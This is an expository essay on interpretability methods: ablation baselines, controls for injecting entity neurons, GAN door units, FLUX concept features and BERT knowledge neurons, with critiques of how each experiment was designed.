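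They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling, which uses the component's value from another random input. About two thirds of the damage from mean ablation therefore came from spoofing, even though the mean was the mildest of the three standard methods.

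An injection experiment involves some intentional spoofing. Mean initialisation gives the later layers a signal that X is an entity, and the question is how much that helps. A starting point optimised to preserve the model's ordinary predictions on placeholder prompts could also be useful. If it were optimised for correct answers, the starting point itself could supply those answers.

The best baseline also varies between models. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) replaced the activations of randomly chosen neurons in attention layers with zero, the mean, the most common value (the "peak") or values from random inputs. With half of the attention neurons replaced in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the peak, 50% with the mean, 48% with zero and 18–27% with random inputs. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words,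 zero did slightly better than the mean and clearly better than the peak with 90% of the neurons replaced.

Pochinkov and colleagues also found neurons with two common values, neither of them zero. The mean of such a neuron lies between the two, at a value it rarely takes. They studied attention neurons because MLP neurons have a more lopsided distribution, but the same problem could easily affect mean initialisation. A neuron with a value of 10 for places and 0 for everything else would average 4.1 over the 200 entities, which is normal for neither group. The problem would be smaller for a true entity cell, because a neuron with a value of 10 for one entity and 0 for the other 199 averages only 0.05.

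Resampling avoids such in-between values. The experimenter would copy the layer's activations from one real entity, such as Trump, and then set the Obama neuron to its Obama value. The Trump neuron would stay active, so the injection would have to overcome a competing entity. Repeating this with many starting entities would be a stricter test of movement than using a single average.

According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), papers often don't state their replacement value, reference distribution or measure of success explicitly, although all three affect the result. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with a different choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did when it reran its main zero-ablation experiments using averages over corrupted inputs instead of zeros.

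### What the wrong cell excludes

The wrong-cell run tests whether activating any entity neuron can raise the probability of a correct answer, perhaps by making the model treat X as someone famous or recall facts of any kind. If so, another entity's neuron should work nearly as well, but it almost never restored an answer.

This is a stronger control than a random neuron, because most neurons in a large network have little effect on any given answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a typical experiment with random neurons by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

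The paper accepts that control as appropriate but finds that it does not always establish what content a group of neurons carries. In its experiments, 12 neurons passed the usual comparison with random neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried content specific to the questions. Yona and colleagues use the same search to find wrong and correct cells, so a wrong cell is at least a neuron that responds strongly and consistently to some name.

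How much the control excludes depends on which wrong cell was used, and the paper describes it only as one "localized to a different entity". If it was drawn at random from the other trustworthy cells, it came from the same category about a third of the time. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of X?" and the correct entity is Canada. A cell for the film *The Shining* is unlikely to produce "Ottawa", but its failure would show only that the Canada cell has something to do with countries. The cell for Peru would be a closer comparison, because it differs from the Canada cell only in the country it represents.

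The Peru neuron also allows a more informative test. If it is a handle on Peru, injecting it should produce "Lima". The wrong-cell run reports only how often the *target's* answer appears, and a low score has at least three possible explanations:

- The wrong cell makes the model answer about its own entity.
- The wrong cell has almost no effect at this strength.
- The injection disrupts the model so badly that it gives no sensible answer.

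The control strongly supports entity cells in the first case, but in the second and third it shows only that the correct cell outperformed a failed injection. Scoring the answer for the wrong cell's own entity (the donor) would distinguish the cases, but Yona and colleagues do not report this score.

The donor needs a different answer from the target. Boston and Pittsburgh are both in the United States, so if the question is which country a city is in, the Boston neuron could give the right answer for Pittsburgh while doing what the hypothesis predicts. This makes it a little surprising that correct answers were rare in the wrong-cell run. If many wrong cells came from the same category as their targets and triggered recall of their own entities, some should have produced the right answer by coincidence. Perhaps most came from other categories, or failed to trigger that recall, or the 109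 questions had few answers in common.

Pass@5 can also hide differences between the controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns that measures that record only right or wrong lose information near the bottom of their range. A wrong cell that lifts the correct answer from 5,000th place to sixth counts as a failure, just like one that leaves it where it was. The mean-only and wrong-cell runs could therefore have different effects even though both score 1.8%. Log-probabilities would show whether a wrong cell makes the correct answer more likely, less likely or neither.

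The two injections may also differ in layer, since the Obama neuron is in layer 2 and the Trump neuron is in layer 1. If each injection takes place in the neuron's own layer, mean initialisation also takes place in different layers, and the two runs no longer start from the same state. Using two cells from the same layer avoids this. Canada, India, Peru, Spain and Sri Lanka all have trustworthy cells in layer 2, so any of them could serve as the wrong cell for the others. The experiment would still need to match the size of the push, since two neurons can differ in both v − m and the length of u.

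Entities that share a neuron, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, cannot serve as each other's controls, because the "wrong" cell would be the correct one. Pairing two such entities by mistake would be rare with 131 trustworthy cells, and it would make the control look more successful than it should, which would count against the hypothesis.

The shared neurons are more useful as test cases. If the neuron for Madrid stands for the city, injecting it should not help with questions about Atlético de Madrid, the football club that shares it. If it stands for the word "Madrid", injecting it might help with questions about either, and the question would determine which facts the model retrieves. There is a hint in the ablation results, where another shared neuron passed the filter for Troy but failed it for Helen of Troy.

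Finally, Yona and colleagues do not state how many wrong cells they tried for each entity, though their wording suggests one. One per entity is enough to estimate how a typical wrong cell performs, but not to show whether the correct cell is the best available. Injecting all 131 cells into all 109 questions would take 14,279 runs at a single α, each needing only the next token. We could then rank each entity's own cell among the 131. The same runs would supply the donor answers wherever the question makes sense for the donor.

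### Selection effects

Trying nine values of α and keeping the best gives an injection nine chances to succeed. If the correct cell has nine chances and the wrong cell has one, the extra attempts may explain some of the gap between their results. Yona and colleagues do not state whether they also searched over α for the wrong cells.

Suppose each wrong cell got one attempt and would pass 1.8% of questions at any α. Trying nine values of α could then raise its score to at most 9 × 1.8%, or about 16%, and to less if it passes the same questions at several values. To reach 63.3%, wrong cells would need to pass at least 7% of questions on average across the nine values, about four times the reported rate. That could happen if the reported run used an unusually poor α for the wrong cells. Otherwise, an unequal search could widen the gap but would not explain most of it.

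A fairer estimate for the correct cells would choose α on one question and score the result on another. The 109 questions cover 79 entities with at most two questions each, so 30 entities have two questions that the model can answer, enough for a small test. Choosing one α on half of the entities and applying it to the other half would use all 79. An initial result can weaken when retested, as in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, where the selected heads had a weak advantage over random heads at first (p = 0.078) and a weaker one in a larger rerun that the experimenters had committed to in advance (p = 0.274).

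The trust filter could introduce a different bias. If it compared injection runs, as the methods section describes, it would discard cells that fail to beat their controls, and the remaining cells would show a gap even if the cells differed only by chance. The reported numbers fit better with the ablation filter described in the results section.

The ablation filter limits the claim to neurons that appear necessary, but passing it does not guarantee a successful injection. The filter may also exclude some sufficient neurons, since ablating a neuron that has a backup elsewhere in the network would have little effect. Injecting the 69 excluded candidates as well would show whether the filter made the results look better or worse.

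Several points favour Yona and colleagues. Their search did not use the answers, so picking the top neuron out of half a million did not favour neurons that happened to produce the right answer. The 61-point gap is also far too large to be a sampling accident. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% intervals run from about 54% to 72% for the correct cells and from 0.2% to 6.5% for each control. Yona and colleagues themselves call a fixed α "an important next step".

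Reporting results for every α would be better still. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that any intervention on an important component is one point on a scale of signed strength, and that the usual ablation methods use uncalibrated points on that scale. On this account, the responses of other components change linearly with strength, so it is hard to estimate the slope from a single point. If the correct answer already rises at α = 1 while the wrong cell leaves it flat, the neuron has its effect at a strength that occurs in ordinary use. If the answer appears only at α = 64 or 128, the injection may still control the model reliably, but it would be much weaker evidence about how the model recalls Obama when it reads his name.

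## Door units in an image generator: the same injection in different contexts

Every entity-cell injection began from mean initialisation, so the results show only how the neurons behave from that kind of starting state. Older experiments on image generators varied the starting state. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched on the same group of units at many places in generated pictures of churches. The units could produce a door on a wall but produced nothing in the sky.

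### How Bau and colleagues found the door units

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. Bau and colleagues studied only the generator. Their generator had learned from unlabelled photographs of church exteriors, so nothing in its training data was labelled as a door.

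The generator builds an image through a stack of layers. Layer 4 has 512 units, each with a separate activation at every position of an 8-by-8 grid laid over the image. The finished image is 256 by 256 pixels, so each grid position corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels. Because the activations are separate, an experimenter can switch on a unit in one part of the image and leave it alone elsewhere.

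To find units related to doors, Bau and colleagues used a separate network that labels every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. They scored each unit by how well its active region matched the pixels labelled "door", dividing the overlap of the two regions by their union. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a door covers 80, and they share 60, the union is 120 and the score is 0.5.

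A high score shows only that the unit is active where doors are. To find units that cause doors, Bau and colleagues measured

δ = E[s(x_inserted)] − E[s(x_ablated)]

where s is the presence of door pixels, x_inserted is the image with the units switched on, and x_ablated is the image with the units set to zero. The averages are over images and positions. They gave each of the 512 units a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to make δ large, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights. The "unit" in this experiment is therefore a group of 20, and the results do not show what any one of them can do alone.

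The search used selected positions. Half already had a door, and the other half had none but would show one if all 512 units took values typical of doors. The search therefore favoured units that work where a door is possible.

### The same 20 units in different places

For each insertion, Bau and colleagues chose one grid position and set the 20 door units there to their mean activations at places where doors occur. The other 492 units at that position kept their values, as did all the units at the other 63 positions. (Mean initialisation instead replaces the values of the units around the injected one with their averages.) They then grouped the results by what the original image had shown at that position.

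Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, but not in trees or in the sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the work, singles out an existing window as a particularly good place to insert a door.

The doors also differed in size, orientation, material and style to suit each building, although the injected values were always the same. The project's website, MIT CSAIL's *GAN Dissection*, contrasts a big, heavy door in a stone wall with a small curtain door in a hut.

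If a door was already there, the insertion could make it larger. The experiment measures success in door pixels, so enlarging an existing door counts the same as creating a new one. Only a new door shows that the units can produce one where there was none.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues later repeated the test in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), with a different selection method and different values. They took the 20 units with the best overlap scores and set each to a level it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. They did this at every grid position in 10,000 images, which makes 640,000 insertions. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially over windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

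The pattern therefore does not depend on the optimised search or on one particular set of injected values. But each experiment used only one injection strength, so a much stronger injection might still produce a door in the sky.

This test complements a wrong-unit control because it changes the location of the injection while keeping the same units. A unit can pass a wrong-unit control and still work only when the injection is on a wall.

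### Why no door appears in the sky

To see where the insertion fails, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at a sample of positions and measured how much the activations changed in each later layer, relative to their usual size. The change grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the same injected values produced a larger change near buildings than near trees or sky.

Bau and colleagues describe this as later layers suppressing or vetoing a door that does not fit, but they do not establish how it happens. The response might be weak because later units amplify the door signal only when there are signs of a building, or because signs of sky cancel it.

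As a toy example, let d, b and s be 1 when the door, building and sky units, respectively, are on, and 0 when they are off. Suppose a later unit draws a door whenever its activation is above zero.

- If the unit needs a building, its activation might be max(0, d + b − 1.5).
- If sky cancels the door, its activation might be max(0, d − 2s).

Both formulas give a door on a building and no door in the sky. An experimenter could tell them apart by inserting the door units in the sky while switching off the sky units. The first formula would still give no door, because there is no building, but the second would give a door.

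Another useful run would set all 512 units at a sky position to values typical of doors. If a door appeared, the 20-unit injection would have failed because it left the other 492 units at that position unchanged. If no door appeared, the surrounding positions would be what prevented it.

### Sufficient in which contexts?

The door units supply something like "door here", and the surroundings determine whether a door appears and what it looks like. More generally, Zhao writes that steering (adding a feature's direction to an activation) suggests "sufficiency in a context".

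An average over contexts can hide how much the effect of an insertion depends on where it is made. Suppose that half of all positions in the church pictures are on buildings, 30% are in the sky and 20% are in trees. If insertion works at 60% of building positions and nowhere else, the overall success rate is 30%. An experimenter would report 60% after testing only buildings, or 0% after testing only sky. All three figures are correct, but readers need the success rate for each context to predict whether a particular insertion will work.

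The contexts also have to be defined independently of the result. If "a suitable place" means a place where a door appears, the units are sufficient in every suitable place by definition. Bau and colleagues avoided this circularity by classifying each position from the original image. For a neuron that represents a city, the equivalent would be to choose the question types, placeholders and starting activations in advance and report a success rate for each.

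Some units may depend on context much less than others. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, compared features inside SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model. The features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into a few interpretable parts. In one test, they strengthened or weakened a feature in an image where it was already active. In another, they gave the model an empty prompt, switched on one feature and switched off all the others in the same block of layers, increasing the feature's strength to make up for the missing ones.

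Features from the block that governs composition often produced recognisable objects even with an empty prompt. Features from the block that adds local detail produced abstract images that were hard to interpret, although many of these features had the expected effect in a suitable picture. Surkov and colleagues think that the local-detail features often need relevant features in earlier and later blocks.

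The evidence for this contrast comes from looking at example images. An empty prompt also produces content of its own, which with the experiment's random seed is something like a painting of nature, and the rest of the network continues to contribute to the image.

The effect of removing a feature from a language model also depends on context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts. Each removal changes the residual stream along the same line, but the later layers can turn that change into different effects on the output. To compare these effects, they measured how each removal shifted the model's next-word scores and averaged the cosine similarity of the shifts over all pairs of contexts.

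Few features had one consistent effect when removed. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features tied to operations, such as copying a word from the prompt. Even the orderly effects usually spread over several directions. Removing a feature does not test sufficiency, but an injection at the same point would pass through the same later layers.

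### Concept and context features in a diffusion model

The GAN experiments did not show whether an unsuitable context merely fails to help an injection or opposes it. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found signs of opposition in FLUX.1[schnell], a newer image generator. FLUX is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. It processes the text and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention.

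Mazur and colleagues trained auxiliary networks to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. They then traced which earlier features raise or lower the activation of a chosen feature. To test the resulting hypotheses, they multiplied a feature's activation by a factor α, as Yona and colleagues did when they suppressed entity cells. Mazur and colleagues used factors as low as −15 or even −60, whereas Yona and colleagues stopped at −3.

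One case study concerned the prompt "a baseball bat on a table". Five *concept features* respond to the words "baseball bat". Five *context features* respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", and influence the bat feature from those words. Mazur and colleagues suppressed each set with α = −15 on 16 prompts, with three random seeds per prompt. Annotators compared each image with the original without knowing which features had been suppressed.

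| Outcome, out of 48 images | Concept features suppressed | Context features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape remains, but no longer a baseball bat | 27.1% | 87.5% |
| Object replaced or gone | 45.8% | 6.3% |

When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the context features, the bat typically became a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the concept features often turned it into something else, such as a ball. When they suppressed both sets, only one image in 48 still showed a recognisable bat.

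The size of the context effect is uncertain. Annotators found the stick-like outcome in 87.5% of the images, but an AI model that labelled the same images found it in only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. Both found the outcome more often with the context features suppressed than with the concept features suppressed.

The context features also work in the other direction. The prompt "a bat" normally produces a flying animal. Amplifying the five baseball context features on ten such prompts, without changing the wording, produced the baseball meaning in 33% of images at α = 30 and 70% at α = 100.

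In another case study, Mazur and colleagues tried to turn a dog into a cat. They had found a text feature that responds to "dog" and lowers the activation of cat features, and they tested it on 12 scenes with three seeds each.

| Intervention on dog prompts | A cat appears |
|---|---|
| Dog features at α = −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Cat-suppressing feature at α = −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features at −20 and cat-suppressing feature at −30 | 13 of 36 |

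Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but almost never replaced it with a cat. Mazur and colleagues conclude that switching concepts requires acting on both the concept that is present and whatever prevents the alternative from appearing.

The comparison is weak because the combined run differs from the dog-only run in both the strength applied to the dog features and the added feature. At −60 the intervention might destroy the animal altogether, while at −20 it might leave something that can become a cat. A run with only the dog features, set to −20, is missing as a control. If that run also produced 13 cats, the cat-suppressing feature would have contributed nothing.

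In an experiment on position, the prompts put a red object on the left. Suppressing the "left" feature at strength 10 moved the object to the right in 39% of images. Amplifying the "right" feature at the same strength as well raised this to 85%. Suppressing "left" alone at strength 30 moved the object in 78% of images, so acting on both features was more effective at low strength but not strictly necessary.

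The effect of an intervention also depends on when it happens during generation. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two of the four denoising steps removed the cat in 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. A report of success by context should therefore include when the experimenter intervened, as well as the prompt.

Mazur and colleagues found their cases through an exploratory search of about 2,000 features, and they tried most interventions at only one or two strengths. The cases show that such interactions exist in this model, but not how common they are.

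The colour experiment shows how much a single context can affect an average. The model tends to draw familiar objects in their usual colours, so it often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Suppressing a red feature and three associated text features raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36.2% to 82.1%, over eight prompts with 30 seeds each. It also destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 images (13.8%), including all 30 for the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The other seven prompts lost the object in only about 3 of 210 images.

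## Knowledge neurons: amplifying a fact that is already in the prompt

Bau and colleagues injected door units into places that had no door, and sometimes no wall. The best-known experiment on facts in language models had a much easier starting point, because the prompt always named the subject of the fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the MLP neurons behind individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They then turned those neurons down or up while the model filled the blank in "The capital of Ireland is __".

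The model was BERT-base, which predicts masked words. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

### How attribution picks about four neurons

Dai and colleagues took 27,738 facts from an existing dataset. The facts cover 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", and each relation comes with eight or nine phrasings on average. For each phrasing, they scored every neuron at the blank, where the model predicts the answer. Let a be a neuron's ordinary activation, and let P(c) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter forces that neuron to c. The score is

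Attr = a · ∫₀¹ P′(s·a) ds

The integral sums the slope of P as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to a, and Dai and colleagues approximate it in 20 steps. For a single neuron, the exact value is P(a) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.33 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.07.

Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To remove them, Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in most phrasings of the fact. They started with a cut-off of 70% of phrasings and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for a relation was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore largely a result of this procedure and does not show that BERT uses four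 neurons to recall a fact.

Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, whereas entity cells are mostly in early ones.

### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues set each fact's neurons to zero in one run and doubled their activations in another. They did the same with neurons chosen by a baseline method that ranks neurons by how active they are.

| Average change in the probability of the correct answer | Set to zero | Doubled |
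|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Baseline neurons | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28 or rise to about 0.52. An answer that starts above 0.77 cannot rise by 31%, so much of the average gain must come from facts the model was less certain about.

The loss from suppression partly follows from how the neurons were selected, because the search ranked them by nearly the same quantity. Doubling is a more independent test because it takes the neuron from a to 2a, while the score covers only the range from 0 to a.

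Doubling a neuron's activation a adds a·v to the residual stream, where v is the neuron's output vector. If a is zero, this adds nothing, so the method can only strengthen a response that the prompt has already produced. Here the prompt supplies both the subject, Ireland, and the relation, capital. The 31% rise is therefore evidence of movement, meaning that the neurons push a prediction that already leans towards Dublin further in that direction. It can't show reconstruction, because the information to be reconstructed is present in every run.

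A test of reconstruction would use "The capital of X is __" and set the neurons to the values they take when the prompt names Ireland. Even if the model answered "Dublin", neurons so close to the output might only be promoting that word. We could check by asking for the currency of X with the same neuron values. The model should favour "euro" if the neurons represent Ireland, but would give the wrong answer if they only promote the word "Dublin".

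### A rival method is not a rival fact

The baseline neurons are active in almost any text. Their average activation was 2.47 in sentences from the web that contained both the subject and the (masked) answer, and 2.24 in random sentences. For the knowledge neurons, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02. The baseline run therefore shows that a neuron can be highly active without having a large effect on the answer. The small effect is also unlikely to be due to a small change in activation, because doubling an activation of 2.5 changes it five times as much as doubling one of 0.5, though the neurons' output vectors may differ in length.

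But the baseline compares two search methods, whereas a wrong-unit control compares neurons that the same method found for different facts. Attribution might tend to find neurons that make BERT more confident in whatever it is about to predict. Those neurons would easily beat the baseline even though they had nothing to do with Ireland. To detect this, we would take the neurons that attribution found for another fact, such as that Kuwait is in Asia, and amplify them on the prompt about Ireland. If the probability of "Dublin" rose by 31% again, the neurons would not be specific to either fact.

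The choice of the other fact matters too. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09, so some of the four neurons seem to belong to "capital of" in general. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among the facts of one relation and set their output vectors to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose by 37–141% for that relation and by 1–10% for others. The strictest comparison for Ireland would use the neurons for another country's capital, leaving out any that the two facts share.

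Kuwait's neurons are probably close to zero when the prompt is about Ireland, so doubling them would change almost nothing, and the knowledge neurons would pass the control automatically. The experimenter has to set the wrong neurons to the values they take for their own fact instead, as the entity-cell experiment did in its wrong-cell run.

When Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts, they used a different control, editing the same number of random neurons. They changed each neuron's output vector from v to v − t + 8t′, where t and t′ are the model's vectors for the old and new answers. The new answer became the top prediction for 34.4% of facts when they edited the selected neurons, and for none when they edited random ones. But a random neuron probably has an activation near zero at the blank, in which case changing its output vector has little effect. The always-active baseline neurons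 would have been a harder comparison. Writing "Madrid" into their output vectors might well have changed the answer about Ireland, along with many unrelated answers.

### Does a shift in probability amount to knowledge?

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) applied the same search to grammar. BERT had to choose between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") determiners before a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, so grammatical number was about as localised as facts are. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used these words.

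Yet editing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the correct and the incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on two other models and two datasets, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

Niu and colleagues' second objection is that the neurons respond to which words tend to occur together, not to the rule of grammar. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". They found similar biases for words such as "sole" and "unified", and conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They found that edits made with ROME, a method that changes facts by rewriting MLP weights, also depended on wording. After an edit to make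 Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but a sentence that began with "Ottawa" still described Ottawa as the capital.

The original claim may still be defensible. Dai and colleagues reported changes in probability, called the experiments "a proof of concept", and noted that some relations might need more neurons for better control. An answer can lose 29% of its probability and still rank first. A fall from 0.80 to 0.57 leaves it first, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.21 puts it behind an alternative at 0.25. The number of overturned answers therefore depends on the model's initial confidence as well as the neurons' influence. BERT got 97–100% of the grammar choices right before the edits, so the correct answer may often have had a wide lead.

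Dai and colleagues can also answer part of the second objection. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active in sentences that called Dublin the capital (6.36 and 5.77) and much less active in some others that mentioned both Dublin and Ireland (1.27 and −0.30), so they respond to more than the two names occurring together. But the word "capital" appears in the first two sentences and not in the others, so the neurons might be responding to that word.

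This reply is enough to defend the claim that the neurons influence the expression of a fact, but not Dai and colleagues' initial hypothesis that the MLP layers store the fact.

### Storage and access

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty when they reactivated memories in mice. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment in which mice received foot shocks in one box while a genetic technique made the active cells in part of the hippocampus sensitive to light. A day later, in a box the mice did not fear, light on the labelled cells made the mice freeze. Mice that had received no shocks during labelling did not freeze, so activating cells with no link to a fear memory was not enough. Mice that had been shocked but whose cells carried only a fluorescent marker, without the light-sensitive channel,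 did not freeze either, so the light itself was not the cause. Another group was close to a wrong-unit control. The experimenters labelled the cells active in a harmless box, stopped the labelling, and then shocked the mice in a different box. These mice had a fear memory, but activating the cells labelled in the harmless box did not make them freeze.

Mayford (2014), in *The search for a hippocampal engram*, calls this a critical finding but argues that it doesn't show where the memory is stored. He uses "engram" to mean the physical change that learning leaves in the brain and that later produces recall. Suppose we could stimulate a mouse's retina exactly as the shock box does. The mouse would probably see the box and freeze, but the fear memory would not be in its retina. In the same way, the labelled cells may represent the box, while the link between the box and the shock is stored somewhere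 else. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a review of the field, also mentions "silent engrams", physical traces that can store a memory even though natural cues cannot reach them.

In a language model, the input vector for a name is like the retina. If we replaced the vector for X with the one for "Ireland", the model would answer "Dublin", but this would not show that that vector stores the capital. Entity cells may similarly give access to facts without storing them.

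Mayford's criteria are a guide to better evidence of storage. He asks researchers to find the change that learning causes, block it to prevent the memory, induce it to create a memory without training, and explain how it produces recall. This would be easier in a network than in a mouse. We could train a model on one new fact, compare the weights before and after, and restore the old weights of selected neurons to see whether the fact disappears. The fact-replacement experiment by Dai and colleagues comes closest to inducing a memory. But they wrote the new answer directly into the neurons, and since edits at other locations can also work, a successful edit does not show where the old fact was stored.

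### From one neuron to a third of the network

Dai and colleagues always changed a fact's neurons together, so their averages don't show the effect of any single neuron. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed units step by step in two Gemma-2 models. They found that a single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, and that neurons associated with certain relations stay active when the input contains no facts of that kind. Removing one sparse autoencoder feature from the stream after an MLP cut the answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron.

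That comparison favours features because a feature can involve many numbers in the stream, so removing one can be a much larger intervention than zeroing one neuron. Chen and colleagues also have to rebuild the whole activation from the autoencoder to leave one feature out. Rebuilding loses some information, so the right reference is a run that rebuilds the activation without removing any features.

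Changing the activation of a single neuron can sometimes change a model's answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They then multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, at least one factor changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This effect is far stronger than the ones Niu and colleagues found, but it too shifts the model toward information it already has, since the prompt names Dallas and the model has evidently worked out Texas. The neuron helps determine whether the model answers with the capital or the state, but not which state the answer is about.

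Arora and colleagues ran a test closer to isolation and needed many more neurons. They kept a set of MLP neurons in the base model and set the others to their mean activations during a subject–verb agreement task. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. So changing one neuron may be enough to change a decision, even if reaching that decision takes hundreds.

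*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) reverses the entity-cell setup of Yona and colleagues, who kept the question in the prompt and removed the entity. Its prompts include the input, such as a country, but no examples showing the task, such as naming the capital. Ernst and colleagues adjusted individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, which they call neurons, at the last token. Across 12 tasks and three models, adjusting 4 to 32 of these neurons was often enough to make the model perform the task. With 64 neurons, average accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98, compared with 0.01 to 0.28 without the intervention.

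These neurons do not act independently, so a group of them can be enough to control the answer even if no single one is. When Ernst and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, some of those with the highest predicted benefit lowered the score of the correct answer. The best strength for one neuron could also depend on which neuron it was paired with. Scaling the 64 neurons with the best individual predictions by one common factor gave an average accuracy of only 0.53 to 0.74.

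Using groups of neurons also complicates the wrong-unit control. Ernst and colleagues used sets of 256 neurons to bring chosen concepts into text written by Gemma-2 9B. Among the 150 concepts that worked well, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so an average set contains at least 64 of them, a quarter of its neurons. A random set would lack these common neurons and might fail for that reason alone. A set for another concept would include most of them, so it better tests whether the other neurons are specific to the chosen concept.

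Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a threshold of a few hundred, though for a different kind of component, the individual dimensions of the residual stream. They recorded only whether each dimension's value was positive or negative, and they defined a concept as a set of dimensions whose signs agree across related words. Flipping these signs during a run lowered the scores of the concept's words, but only after some 200 to 500 dimensions had been flipped. Flipping random dimensions, or those of an unrelated set, had no effect.

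Forcing the dimensions towards the concept's signs also had no effect, and Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that this edit can suppress a concept but not induce it. By their own account, though, the dimensions already had the expected signs, so the edit had little left to change. As with doubling a knowledge neuron, the starting state limits what we can learn. They did induce concepts 60–77% of the time when they instead took a pattern from the model's output weights and added it to the attention layers. The dimensions that matter for this pattern barely overlap with those that detect the concept, so an experiment that picks a unit by its response and then injects it may be using the wrong unit.

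Intervening on even a very large group of units can leave the output mostly unchanged. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, asked Llama 3 8B which of five personality traits a questionnaire statement described. For each trait, they selected the 30% of MLP units that responded most selectively to it. They then held the target trait's units at the 99th percentile of their own activity and the original trait's units at the 1st percentile. Unlike multiplying activity by an arbitrary factor, this keeps each unit within its normal range. However, so many units may never take such extreme values together in ordinary use.

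When they did this in layer 16, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from that layer's activations switched to the target in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's answer was harder to change. Intervening throughout the network changed it to the target in at most about half of cases, often with spillover into a third trait, and intervening in layer 16 alone hardly ever worked. The later layers evidently do not rely on the same information as the classifier. Changing a representation, as measured by a classifier, is therefore weaker evidence of causal control over the model's behaviour than changing its answer.

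### Large effects are easy to find in a large search

Ranking thousands of neurons by their influence on an answer will always turn up some with a large influence. If the effects of BERT's 36,864 neurons were pure chance and followed a bell curve, the largest would still be about four standard deviations from the average. The top-ranked neurons will therefore almost certainly have larger effects than random neurons or neurons chosen for their activity, so a larger effect is weak evidence that they represent the fact.

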